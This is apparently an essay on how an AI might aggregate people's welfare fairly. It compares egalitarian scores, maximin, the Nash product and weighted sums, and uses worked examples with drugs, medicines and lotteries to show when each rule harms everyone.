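A disease will kill everyone who goes untreated, and there is time to produce only one of two drugs. The first will certainly save 99% of people, but no one can tell which 99%. The second has a 90% chance of saving everyone and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The AI subtracts a penalty for inequality, so the first drug scores 0.99 − 0.099, or about 0.89. The second scores 0.9, with no penalty, because everyone lives or everyone dies. The AI therefore produces the second drug, which gives everyone a 10% risk of death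 instead of 1%.

This score can also do harm when outcomes are certain. It is 0 if everyone dies and 0.4 − 0.49 = −0.09 if 40% survive. The AI therefore prefers everyone's death to the survival of 40%, or of any group smaller than half the population. Philosophers call this "levelling down": equality increases because the better-off lose, and nobody gains. Those who die in both outcomes might be indifferent between them. But if everyone also suffered a little before dying and ended up at −0.05, the score would be −0.05. The AI would still prefer this to the survival of 40%, though everyone would be worse off.

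A gain to one person can lower the score. If someone's utility is *z* standard deviations above the average, a small gain to them raises the standard deviation *z* times as much as it raises the average. If *z* exceeds 1, the AI counts the gain as a loss. When fewer than half the population survive, *z* exceeds 1 for every survivor.

Hall and colleagues give an example with the Gini index, a widely used measure of inequality. One option costs two people 1 and 2, and another costs each of them 3. The index is 1/6 for the first option and 0 for the second, so a system that minimised the index would choose the second, which is worse for both people. Three other common measures give the same ranking. Hall and colleagues allow an average combined with a penalty for inequality, provided the total always improves when any one person's cost falls.

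The standard deviation meets this condition only with a very small weight. In a group of *n* people, nobody can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average, so the weight can be at most 1/√(*n* − 1). That is about 0.1 for a hundred people and 0.001 for a million. A penalty equal to half the average gap between two people, which is related to the Gini index, meets the condition at full weight. With that penalty, the score is *s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*², which rises with every life saved.

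Meeting the condition prevents levelling down, but the AI can still make errors when outcomes are uncertain. The table shows, for each score, the highest risk of all 1,000 people dying that an AI using that score would accept to avoid the certain death of ten of them.

| Score | Accepts a shared risk up to |
|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 1% |
| Sum of square roots | 1% |
| Average minus half the average gap between two people | 1.99% |
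| 90% average utility, 10% utility of the worst-off | 10.9% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 10.95% |
| Maximin | anything below 100% |

Summing square roots causes no mistake in this case because 0 and 1 are their own square roots. The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising. An AI that gives the worst-off person only a tenth of the weight would let everyone's risk of death rise almost elevenfold, though its designer might expect the rule to be close to utilitarian.

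### Why shared risks score well

When each person either lives or dies and the score treats everyone alike, the score depends only on the number of deaths, *k*, and can be written *w(k)*. If everyone is equally likely to die, each person's risk is the expected number of deaths divided by the size of the population. Everyone then prefers the option with fewer expected deaths. The AI will always agree only if each additional death lowers *w* by the same amount.

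Under an egalitarian rule, the first deaths lower the score most, because they create inequality. Later deaths lower it less, or even raise it, because outcomes become more equal as the deaths approach the whole population. Under maximin, for example, the first death in a population of 1,000 lowers the score to its minimum, and the other 999 don't change it. As a result, a gamble between no deaths and the death of everyone scores higher than the same expected number of deaths for certain. The AI will therefore choose the gamble even when it somewhat increases the expected number of deaths.

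Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, reached the same curve from a different idea of equality, in which people should face equal risks, whatever happens to them afterwards. Take two people with independent risks of death *p* and *q*. The expected score is

*w(0)* + (*p* + *q*)(*w(1)* − *w(0)*) + *pq*(*w(0)* − 2*w(1)* + *w(2)*).

Suppose the planner can move risk from one person to the other but cannot change the total, *p* + *q*. Only the last term can then change, and *pq* is largest when the two risks are equal. So the planner prefers equal risks exactly when *w(0)* + *w(2)* is greater than 2*w(1)*, that is, when the planner prefers an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. Keeney calls this attitude "risk prone" and shows that it conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

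Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, illustrate the conflict with three buildings in an earthquake zone. A planner can protect two completely and leave the third to collapse, or spread the money so that each has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. The expected number of collapses is one under both plans, but only the unequal plan guarantees exactly one. Under the equal plan, if the buildings collapse independently, there is a 30% chance that none collapses and a 26% chance that two or three do. If they can only collapse together, there is a one-in-three chance of losing all three. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when the planner does not know how the collapses are connected, more equal protection always means more uncertainty about the total loss.

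Keeney's conflict depends on the risks being independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard et al., 2018) points out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and works out when more equality and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. The conflict also disappears if the planner draws lots to decide which building to leave unprotected, because all three then face the same risk beforehand and exactly one collapses.

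Many people have the opposite attitude to an egalitarian AI's. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to compare the certain death of one person, not yet identified, with independent risks of 1/*N* for everyone in a population of *N*. Each person's risk is the same either way. A majority showed an aversion to catastrophes, which favours the certain death because that option rules out two or more deaths.

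Building this aversion to large death tolls into the AI's score would also make the AI choose what is worse for everyone. Suppose the AI's penalty is the square of the number of deaths. For 1,000 people, a 1% chance that all die has an average penalty of 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000. The certain death of 99 people chosen by lot has a penalty of 99² = 9,801. So the AI chooses the 99 deaths, and each person's risk rises from 1% to 9.9%. As with equality, the problem disappears if the people themselves have the aversion and their utilities already include it.

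Fleurbaey defends the preference for shared risks. He considers a hazard that gives two people a 50% risk of death each. On his approach, preventing the hazard is most important if it is certain to kill exactly one of them, less important if their risks are independent, and least important if they will live or die together. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill is worse than one that may spare everyone. He argues that the contrary wish to avoid catastrophes is an illusion. In his view, it attracts people because the loss of a whole generation would endanger later ones, but a full list of the people affected would already include those later generations. An AI that counts only people now alive would miss that further loss, so in its case the wish to avoid catastrophes would have a real basis.

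### "Someone will certainly lose"

Defenders of ex post rules can accept everything so far and deny that unanimity matters when it rests on ignorance. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 2, or toss a coin that gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. The toss gives each of them 2 on average, so neither minds which option the AI chooses. But the AI knows that the toss will leave one of them with nothing, and that person would object if they could see how the coin will land. Fleurbaey argues that an AI that treats the two options as equal respects only people's uninformed preferences, and that informed preferences normally deserve priority.

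The same argument can outweigh a small unanimous preference. Suppose the equal option gave Ann and Bob 1.9 each. Both would then slightly prefer the toss, but its loser would end up 1.9 worse off than under the equal option. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives a similar real example. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force had to decide whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. Screening brings many women false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, and saves a few from dying of breast cancer. It could therefore be slightly worse for each woman in expectation and still greatly benefit the women who would otherwise end up worst off.

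The argument relies on an imagined observer who shares the AI's values but knows the true state of the world. If the coin is tossed, the observer sees one person with 4 and one with 0, whichever way it lands. The AI doesn't know who will get 0, but an impartial choice doesn't depend on who it is. So if the observer would prefer 1.9 for each person in either case, the AI has a good reason to prefer it now.

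In the two cases with mass death, the AI cannot predict what the observer would choose. A fully informed observer would choose the second drug if it works and the drug that saves 99% if it does not. The AI does not know whether the second drug works, so it has to weigh both possibilities, as each patient does. No patient's preference depends on ignorance of who will lose. Fleurbaey himself thinks that unanimity is compelling when people share a risk equally, because it is then not certain that anyone will lose.

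The maximin case is similar. The gamble has a 99% chance of killing everyone. In that event, an informed observer could choose it over ten deaths only by judging a thousand deaths to be no worse than ten. Maximin implies that they are no worse, but this is a separate judgment that full information does not support.

The square-root case lies in between. The observer knows that 99 people will get nothing from the draw, and those 99 would rather have 0.02 each. So the argument applies, but it only shows that the AI may consider the final distribution, not how much weight equality should get. Giving up 98% of everyone's expected utility so that the losers gain 0.02 each is far from the moderate sacrifice that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe. The argument is persuasive when the unanimous preference is slight and someone is certain to suffer a large loss. Most harms that deserve to be called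 disasters don't meet these conditions.

Anna Mahtani raises a different doubt about unanimity in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, where she argues that the principle is not fully defined when it compares people's prospects. Frege's puzzle is that one may know something about a person under one name but not under another. Each of the 1,000 people in the maximin case has a 1% risk of dying in the lottery when identified by their ordinary name. But "the first person chosen", who is also one of the 1,000, is certain to die.

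Mahtani considers two ways to complete the definition and prefers the more demanding one, which counts an option as better for everyone only if it is better under every such description. By that definition, the lot is not better for everyone than the gamble, because "the first person chosen" has a small chance of surviving the gamble. The maximin AI would then violate no unanimous preference, but all 1,000 people could still object to its choice, and 990 of them would be expected to die.

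Fleurbaey found a more troublesome problem for his own view. It concerns risks that affect only some people, so that nobody is certain to lose. Heads and tails are equally likely in these three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | Ann 4.01, Bob 2 | Ann 0.01, Bob 2 |
| Both gamble together | Ann 2.99, Bob 2.99 | Ann 0.99, Bob 0.99 |

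The safe option gives Ann and Bob 2 each. If Ann gambles alone, she expects 2.01 and Bob is unaffected, so her gamble seems better than the safe option. If they gamble together, each expects 1.99, so the safe option seems better than the joint gamble. It follows that Ann's gamble is better than the joint gamble. But an AI that cares enough about equality will prefer the joint gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails, because either way the result is more equal than if Ann had gambled alone, and the total is almost the same.

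The AI must therefore either stop Ann from taking a favourable risk that affects nobody else or reject an option that it knows will turn out better by its own standard. Fleurbaey proves that an AI which does neither has to follow a weighted sum, and he calls this result a serious challenge to concern for inequality in general. The people unaffected by a risk may even be dead, so the AI might have to consider the welfare of past generations before letting living people take a chance. Fleurbaey replies that this is less strange than it sounds, because people do worry about risks that could leave their descendants worse off than their ancestors, and principles of sustainability express the same concern.

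### How much can people lose?

Harsanyi's theorem separates an AI that follows a weighted sum from one that does not, and it treats a slight departure in the same way as a drastic one. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, supplies a measure of how far the AI departs. Let *v* be the AI's VNM utility. Look at every pair of lotteries in which nobody prefers *y* to *x*, and let *e* be the most by which *v(y)* ever exceeds *v(x)*. If the AI respected unanimity perfectly, *e* would be 0. Nascimento proves that there is always a weighted sum,

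*S* = *c₁u₁* + … + *cₙuₙ* + *d*,

with no negative weights, that differs from *v* by at most *e*/2 on every lottery. When the set of outcomes is finite, the distance to the closest such sum is exactly *e*/2.

This gives a limit on the harm. If the AI chooses *y* over *x*, then *v(y)* is at least *v(x)*. Since *S* is never more than *e*/2 away from *v*,

*S(y)* ≥ *v(y)* − *e*/2 ≥ *v(x)* − *e*/2 ≥ *S(x)* − *e*.

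So no choice can reduce the weighted sum by more than *e*.

The AI that subtracts the standard deviation gives a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if half the population, chosen by lot, will certainly die. It gives a score of 0.5 to an even chance that everyone or no one survives. Each person has a 50% chance of survival in both cases, so nobody prefers either, but the AI prefers the gamble by 0.5 on its own scale. No violation can be larger, because the standard deviation of utilities between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so *e* = 0.5. The closest weighted sum is the average survival rate minus 0.25, which differs from the AI's score by at most 0.25, as the theorem requires.

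The AI therefore never makes a choice that lowers the expected survival rate by more than 50 percentage points. The choice of drug lowered it by 9. The 50-point limit offers little comfort, though, because the AI can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, the AI would choose a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone over saving half the population for certain. That choice lowers the expected survival rate by 49.9 percentage points.

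The number *e* is meaningful only relative to the range of the AI's scores. Dividing all the scores by 100 would reduce *e* to 0.005 without changing any choice. The weights in the sum would shrink by the same factor, so the possible loss in lives would stay the same. Nascimento notes that once *e* is as large as the range of the AI's scores, the condition excludes nothing.

Maximin almost reaches that point. With 1,000 people, one certain death scores 0 and a 99.9% chance that everyone survives scores 0.999, even though each person's risk is the same in both cases. So *e* is 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the theorem guarantees only that no choice will lose more than 999 expected lives out of 1,000.

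The limit is more useful for mild rules. If an AI gives 10% of the weight to the worst-off person and 90% to the average, *e* is just under 0.1, so no choice it makes reduces the survival rate by more than 10 percentage points. A weight of 1% would lower the limit to one point. Designers could choose the weight based on how much expected loss they will tolerate for the sake of equality, though in a population of eight billion, one percentage point is 80 million people.

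Like Harsanyi's theorem, Nascimento's limit doesn't specify whose utility counts, so an AI that serves only one person has an *e* of 0, whatever it does to everyone else.

### How likely is the harm?

Nascimento's theorem, like Harsanyi's, proves only that a bad choice is possible, not how often an AI will face one. A rule that fails once in a trillion decisions, and does little harm when it fails, might still be worth having for the good it does in the others.

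Most egalitarian scores lead to serious mistakes in life-and-death choices only when one option's risks are shared and another's are independent. Suppose an AI acts for a million people and chooses between two road schemes, each of which exposes everyone to a small, independent risk of death. The share who survive is then almost certain in advance, so any score that rises with that share will favour the scheme with the lower risk, as everyone does.

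Maximin applied to whole lives is an exception, and it would be unwise to assume that it rarely leads to the dangerous choice. In a population of millions, somebody will die young under any ordinary policy. If dying young is the worst thing that can happen to a person, all these policies score 0, and a maximin AI ranks a good health service no higher than a bad one. But a plan with any chance, however small, that nobody dies young scores more than 0, whatever happens to people otherwise. An AI that looked hard enough for such a plan might well find one.

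For the other scores, much depends on how widely each decision applies. When a hundred hospitals choose treatments separately, they will make different mistakes and their losses will partly average out, but one AI choosing for all of them can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Its options will include more shared risks, and an egalitarian score will favour these over safer ways of spreading the treatments. Searching through many options makes this worse, since the AI needs to find only one catastrophic gamble that scores higher than every safe option.

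The AI may also misjudge which risks are shared. In the earthquake example of Blanchet and colleagues, how correlated the collapses are depends on the soil, the position of the epicentre and the alignment of the buildings, all of which are hard to estimate. An AI that takes the final distribution into account has to estimate such correlations before it can score an option, while a utilitarian AI needs only each person's own risk.

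The risk is much lower in the systems for which engineers now propose egalitarian scores. Hall and colleagues stress that each of these systems divides one resource, repeats its decision many times and measures the results. If a power grid cuts too much of everybody's solar output in the morning, the operators can see the loss and correct it by the afternoon. Patients who depend on a single drug would have no such chance for a correction if it failed.

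## Can an AI be fair through bargaining or lotteries and still avoid harm to all?

The egalitarian AIs that would gamble with a whole population's lives all score final outcomes first and then average the scores. An AI with an ex ante rule works out each person's expected utility before considering fairness. In a single choice, this prevents unanimous harm, because if everyone expects more from A than from B, the lowest expectation and the product of everyone's expected gains are both higher in A. An ex ante maximin AI would choose ten deaths by lottery over the gamble with all 1,000 lives, because each person has a 99% chance of surviving the lottery and a 1% chance of surviving the gamble.

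An AI that prefers fair lotteries must give up the independence axiom. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued, against Harsanyi, that fairness justifies giving it up. Suppose Gita and Hugo both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, and it would do one as much good as the other. On Diamond's view, tossing a coin for the dose is better than giving it to Gita, because the toss gives Hugo a chance.

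An expected-utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer the coin toss to both gifts, because it never values a lottery above its best outcome. Ex ante maximin does prefer the toss, scoring it 0.5 and either gift 0. This preference violates independence. Suppose the AI is indifferent between the two gifts. If each gift is mixed, half and half, with giving the dose to Hugo, one mixture is the coin toss and the other gives Hugo the dose for certain. Independence requires the AI to be indifferent between these mixtures too, but ex ante maximin ranks the toss higher.

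Defenders of weighted sums can accept part of this. If Hugo finds it easier to lose a toss than to see the AI favour Gita, his utilities reflect this, and the weighted sum can be higher for the toss. Diamond's objection still stands for people who think the toss is fairer even if neither Gita nor Hugo cares how the AI decides.

### The Nash product

The best-known ex ante rule is the Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It requires a baseline, the utility *dᵢ* that person *i* would have without an agreement. The AI considers only options that leave nobody below their baseline, and picks the one with the largest value of

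(*U₁* − *d₁*) × … × (*Uₙ* − *dₙ*),

where *Uᵢ* is person *i*'s expected utility. (A training method called Nash learning from human feedback is a different idea, which concerns the equilibrium of a game.) With baselines of 0, the toss between Gita and Hugo scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and either gift scores 1 × 0 = 0.

The rule does not require anyone to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Multiplying all of Gita's utilities by ten makes every option's product ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same. This is the rule's main attraction for Garrabrant (2022) in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the first post in his series on geometric rationality, which he named after the geometric mean. A weighted sum requires a weight and a scale for each person, and maximin requires a scale and a zero point. Garrabrant has some ideas about how to set the weights and zero points,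 but he says he has none for the scales.

The scales matter because each rule has its own utility monster, which Garrabrant illustrates with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so an AI that adds up utilities devotes almost all its resources to cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and would get very little utility from even the best possible world. He is therefore always the worst-off person, so a maximin AI devotes almost all its resources to him.

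Garrabrant shows that the sum and maximin agree on one particular scale, provided the AI may use lotteries and everyone can gain at once. On this scale, each person gains exactly 1 from the option with the largest product of gains. If another option had a larger sum of gains, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the sum. But when all gains equal 1, a small change in their sum is almost exactly the change in the sum of their logarithms, so the product would rise too. The product is already at its maximum, so no other option can have a larger sum. Nobody can then gain more than 1 unless somebody else gains less, so the option is also best under maximin. After a reader's question, Garrabrant added that other options can also have this property unless everyone has to end up with the same utility.

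### Fixed weights and changing weights

The Nash product and weighted sums are also connected more generally. Each option can be represented as a point whose coordinates are people's expected utilities. If the AI can use lotteries, these points form a convex set, because a lottery between two options lies on the line that joins them. For any efficient point, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, some set of weights gives that point the largest weighted sum. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a post critical of geometric rationality, explains this with a line that just touches the edge of the set, whose slope gives the weights.

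Suppose Gita's gain *x* and Hugo's gain *y* can be any positive numbers for which *x*² + 4*y*² is at most 4. The Nash product *xy* is largest when *x* is √2, about 1.41, and *y* is half of that, about 0.71. The same point maximises the weighted sum *x* + 2*y*. The weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so Hugo's gain, which is half of Gita's, counts twice as much. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell whether the AI was maximising the Nash product or the weighted sum.

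The two rules give different results when the options change. If the limit becomes *x*² + *y*² ≤ 4, maximizing the Nash product gives Gita and Hugo gains of 1.41 each, as equal weights would. An AI that had fixed its weights at 1 and 2 would instead give Gita 0.89 and Hugo 1.79. A utilitarian AI uses the same weights for every decision, while the weights implicit in the Nash product depend on the available options.

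The sum is also less decisive when the edge of the set is straight. If an AI divides $100 between two people for whom every dollar is worth the same, a weighted sum either gives everything to one of them or is indifferent between all divisions. The Nash product selects an even split. Supporters of the product emphasise this difference, but *Total utilitarianism is fine* calls the objection to the sum "quite silly", because people value an extra dollar less the more they have. This makes the edge curve, so the sum favours a compromise too. That reply works for money but not for Gita and Hugo's single dose, where the only compromises are lotteries, because expected utilities always vary along a straight line as the probabilities change.

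The same post objects that geometric and maximin rules add risk aversion that the people themselves lack. This is true of the ex post versions, which apply the rule to people's utilities in each outcome before taking the expectation. But an AI that multiplies people's expected utilities is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all of those people are, so it meets Harsanyi's indifference condition and violates only the independence axiom.

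### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the AI tosses the coin for the medicine and Gita wins. Before handing over the dose, the AI compares its options again. Giving Gita the dose now means an expected benefit of 1 for her and 0 for Hugo, while another toss would give each of them about 0.5. So the AI tosses again, and the same comparison leads it to keep tossing. If every toss reduces the medicine's remaining value by 1%, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 tosses, and nobody has received the dose. Each toss was the fairest option when the AI made it, but before the first toss, both Gita and Hugo would have wanted the AI to stop after one.

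Foresight alone does not solve the problem, because an AI that could predict its later choices would know it would break any resolution to stop tossing. It would have to make the first toss final, for example by giving the dose to a courier with orders to deliver it to the winner.

An AI can also harm everyone without repeating a toss if it applies an ex ante rule to one decision at a time. Suppose there are two medicines whose benefits add up. The first is worth 10 to Gita and 1 to Hugo, and the second is worth 1 to Gita and 10 to Hugo. The AI considers the first medicine alone and gives it to Gita with probability *p*, so the expected gains are 10*p* for Gita and 1 − *p* for Hugo. If it maximizes the product of these gains, it sets *p* to ½ and tosses a coin. It does the same for the second medicine, so Gita and Hugo each expect 5.5 in total. Each would have received 10 if the AI had given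 Gita the first medicine and Hugo the second.

Ex ante maximin is worse. To equalise what Gita and Hugo expect from the first medicine, the AI has to give it to Hugo ten times out of eleven, even though he hardly benefits from it. Each of them then expects only about 1.8 from the two medicines together.

The loss grows with the number of people. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 medicines, each worth 10 to a different person and 1 to everyone else. If an AI applies the Nash product to each medicine separately, each person's expected value is 1.09 instead of 10. A utilitarian AI with equal weights gives every medicine to the person who needs it, even if it makes the decisions years apart, because its weights stay the same. This failure is harder to notice than the endless tossing because each lottery looks fair.

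### Keeping to a plan

In both cases, the remedy is for the AI to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. For the single dose, the best plan is to toss a coin once and give the dose to the winner. For the two medicines, the best plan is to give each person the one they need.

Garrabrant relies on this remedy when he argues against independence later in the series. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city, and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. As Bob will probably get what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. Under the Nash product, these gains would lead to the choices he describes:

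| Move to | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California | 4 | 20 | 80 |

With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 4 and Bob expects 16.8, for a product of 67.2. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 4.4 and Bob expects 16.2, for a product of 71.3. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their order, which violates independence.

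The usual objection is that a trader could exploit the couple. They choose the plan with Atlanta, the job falls through, and the trader offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they now preferred Boston, they would pay. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because Bob did very well in the possible worlds where he got the job, and in return he accepts Atlanta in this one. Decision theorists call such an agent "updateless", because it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned the outcome.

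An agent like this is closer to a utilitarian than the argument over independence suggests. Plans form a convex set too, so the couple's plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights are inversely proportional to the gains they expect from the plan, 4.4 for Alice and 16.2 for Bob, so one unit for Alice counts as much as 3.7 units for Bob. After the job falls through, Atlanta is worth 2 more than Boston to Alice and 3 less to Bob. With these weights Atlanta is clearly better, so the couple have no reason to pay the trader. They break independence only when choosing the weights, and once they have adopted the plan they act exactly as a utilitarian with those weights would.

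The plan for the single dose is consistent with giving Gita and Hugo equal weight. It is then equally good for either to have the medicine, so the coin only breaks a tie, and there is no reason to toss again. An AI that follows its plan also avoids unanimous harm in every situation it foresaw, because a change that was better for everyone in that situation would have made the whole plan better for everyone.

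One objection from readers of the series was that Bob would still be happier in Boston, whatever he had agreed, so the couple should move there and have Bob compensate Alice, as a form of insurance. Garrabrant accepted that people who can transfer utility at a constant rate should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards, but said he had deliberately picked a decision too big for compensation. Another reader proposed counting the job offer as part of the outcome, so that living in Atlanta could have a different utility depending on whether there had been an offer. The couple then satisfy the axiom, but almost any behaviour can satisfy it if outcomes may include so much detail.

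One reader recalled an example with two AIs that might merge. The first gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the second if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that maximised the sum would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Someone else suggested that the two AIs toss a coin they both trust, then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. The lottery would not be part of the new AI's preferences, so it would never have a reason to toss again.

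Keeping to a plan can leave someone worse off, as when Bob has to live in Atlanta because of a job he never got. Garrabrant goes further and suggests that even if the couple had never discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through, they might still follow the plan they would have agreed to. An AI that reasoned this way for many people would have to decide how far back to go. If Hugo once had excellent prospects that came to nothing, the AI could refuse him help now because of those prospects. Each starting date produces different weights, and none is obviously the right one.

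Commitment also makes an AI harder to correct. People who do badly under the plan will ask to reopen it, and an AI that agreed would go back to tossing coins. No plan can cover everything, either. When something unforeseen happens, the AI can apply its old weights, which may no longer seem fair, or bargain again and risk the losses that come from making decisions separately.

### Would an advanced AI drop these preferences anyway?

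*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) finds fault with every step of an argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility whatever their designers intend. Some writers on AI argue that a trader can lead any agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory through a series of deals to a sure loss, and that highly capable systems will obey the axioms because they would not let this happen. If this argument were right, an advanced AI would not keep following an ex ante rule.

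Bales accepts that there are arguments about certain losses for the axioms of completeness (the ability to compare any two options), transitivity and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount, which is strange but not a certain loss.

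Capable agents may also keep preferences that somebody could exploit. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, although this can give them circular preferences like those that made the three neighbours lose their large park. Such preferences do no damage until someone knows about them and has the means and the wish to exploit them. A swindler can more easily use false information, which works just as well on an expected-utility maximiser.

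Removing the inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and exact expected-utility calculations become intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor, since that successor would give something up to swap C for A in cases where the AI itself prefers C.

Finally, Bales argues that the conclusion would tell us little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if we have enough freedom in assigning utilities. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have circular preferences, but they could be maximising utility if their favourite changes over time. The reader who wanted to include Bob's job offer in the outcome was using the same freedom.

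Bales still makes the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they are likely to meet. Designers therefore have a real choice about whether their AI obeys independence. But Bales's point that exploitation needs a willing exploiter is less reassuring here, because an AI that keeps tossing coins, or holds a separate lottery for each medicine, wastes what it has without a trader's help. He acknowledges in a note that ordinary events can cause losses like these, and a system that distributes things among people would face them all the time. Its developers would surely notice the endless tossing, but they might never notice the waste from the separate lotteries.

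### Large losses for some people

An ex ante AI that keeps to a good plan can still make choices that many people would regard as disastrous. Suppose it must choose, without drawing lots, between gains of 100 for Gita and 1 for Hugo, and gains of 49 for Gita and 2.1 for Hugo. The products of their gains are 100 and 102.9, so it picks the second option. If the units are months of healthy life, Gita loses more than four years so that Hugo can have about one extra month. This is not unanimous harm, because Hugo prefers it. If the AI could draw lots, it would choose the second option with a probability of about 53%, which gives Gita 73 and Hugo 1.6 on average.

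Someone who thinks people's utilities are not comparable will deny that Gita's loss is larger than Hugo's gain. The rule takes into account only that her gain falls by 51% while his more than doubles. The example is an objection only for people who think we can sometimes tell that one person's loss is much greater than another's gain. That is hard to deny when the loss and gain are measured in months of life.

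With this many people, ex ante maximin allows far more extreme trades than the Nash product does. Suppose that under one option 999 people gain 100 each and one person gains 1, and that under another all 1,000 gain 1.01. An AI using maximin chooses the second, so 999 people give up almost all their gains to give one person an extra 0.01. An AI using the Nash product would halve the gains of 999 people only if the remaining person's gain grew by a factor of at least 2⁹⁹⁹, a number with 301 digits.

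But if one person stays at their baseline whatever the AI does, every option has a product of 0, and the AI has no reason to prefer curing everyone else to doing nothing. A designer would have to leave that person out of the calculation or adjust their baseline.

Another way to protect individuals is to set a minimum for each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise a utilitarian sum while limiting the harm to any person or group, for cases where people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If the limit is a minimum expected utility for each person, a single choice cannot leave everyone worse off than another available option would, because that option would also meet the minimums and have a larger sum. But when a minimum affects the choice, it acts like extra weight for the person it protects. The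 effective weights then vary with the options again, so the AI should apply the minimums to its whole plan and not to each decision.

### Baselines and threats

The outcome that maximizes the Nash product depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Gita and Hugo can share 100 units of utility if they agree, and each would have 40 if they don't. Maximizing the Nash product splits the 20 units they gain by agreeing evenly, so each ends up with 50. Now Hugo threatens to wreck Gita's property if they fail to agree, which would leave him with 30 and her with nothing. If the AI accepts this as the new baseline, there are 70 units to split, so Hugo gets 30 + 35 = 65 and Gita gets 35. Hugo gains 15 units by making the threat, even though carrying it out would reduce his own utility from 40 to 30.

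If Gita refuses to give in and Hugo carries out his threat, they end up with 0 and 30 instead of 50 each. So the rule gives people a reason to make threats that would harm everyone if carried out. The 1% of people who could demand a hell for everyone else exploit the same weakness. A utilitarian AI ignores such threats, because subtracting a baseline from each person's utility lowers every option's total by the same amount. Garrabrant notes that the sum needs no zero points.

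Designers could refuse to let threats count, but they would still have to choose the zero point, the outcome from which each person's gains are measured. For example, neighbours would have to pay a factory to stop polluting if it may pollute by default, but the factory would have to pay them for permission if it may not. If the zero point were the state of the world when the AI starts work, people would have a reason to seize what they can beforehand. Garrabrant suggests using some kind of default world that everyone can do at least as well as, but he offers no method for finding it.

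### Which rule do people find fairer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer proposals with the largest Nash product (the groups' benefits multiplied together) to those with the largest sum. Participants imagined advising a health department and picked "the best compromise" from three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life. In one example, a proposal saves two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a much larger product.

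The main experiment used 18 cases in which the two rules disagreed. Many people struggle with so many numbers, so the experiment also used charts. Some participants saw a chart in which area represented the sum, some saw one in which volume represented the product, and others saw both or neither.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
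| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would give 33% for each option. People did not favour the sum even when they saw the chart designed to represent it. Without charts, only 42% picked the right option when both rules favoured the same one, so many people probably found the numbers alone hard to use. The participants were all American online workers, and only about a fifth of those who tried the qualifying test passed it.

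Moore and colleagues also gave the task to language models. When given no description of either rule, GPT-4, a model from 2023, chose the product rule's option in 63 of the 72 cases where the two rules disagreed, and never chose the sum rule's option. But it chose the shared option in only 16 of the 40 cases where the rules agreed, so it cannot simply have been applying the product rule.

The results provide little evidence for or against maximising the sum of VNM utilities. The options were stated in dollars, days, minutes and years, and a person who values each extra dollar less than the one before can prefer $51 for everyone on utilitarian grounds. As Moore and colleagues point out, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. They also tried sums with a penalty for inequality, and two of these led to the same choices as the product in every case, so the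 results can't distinguish the product from those two rules. All the outcomes were certain, so participants never had to choose between the independence axiom and a fair lottery.

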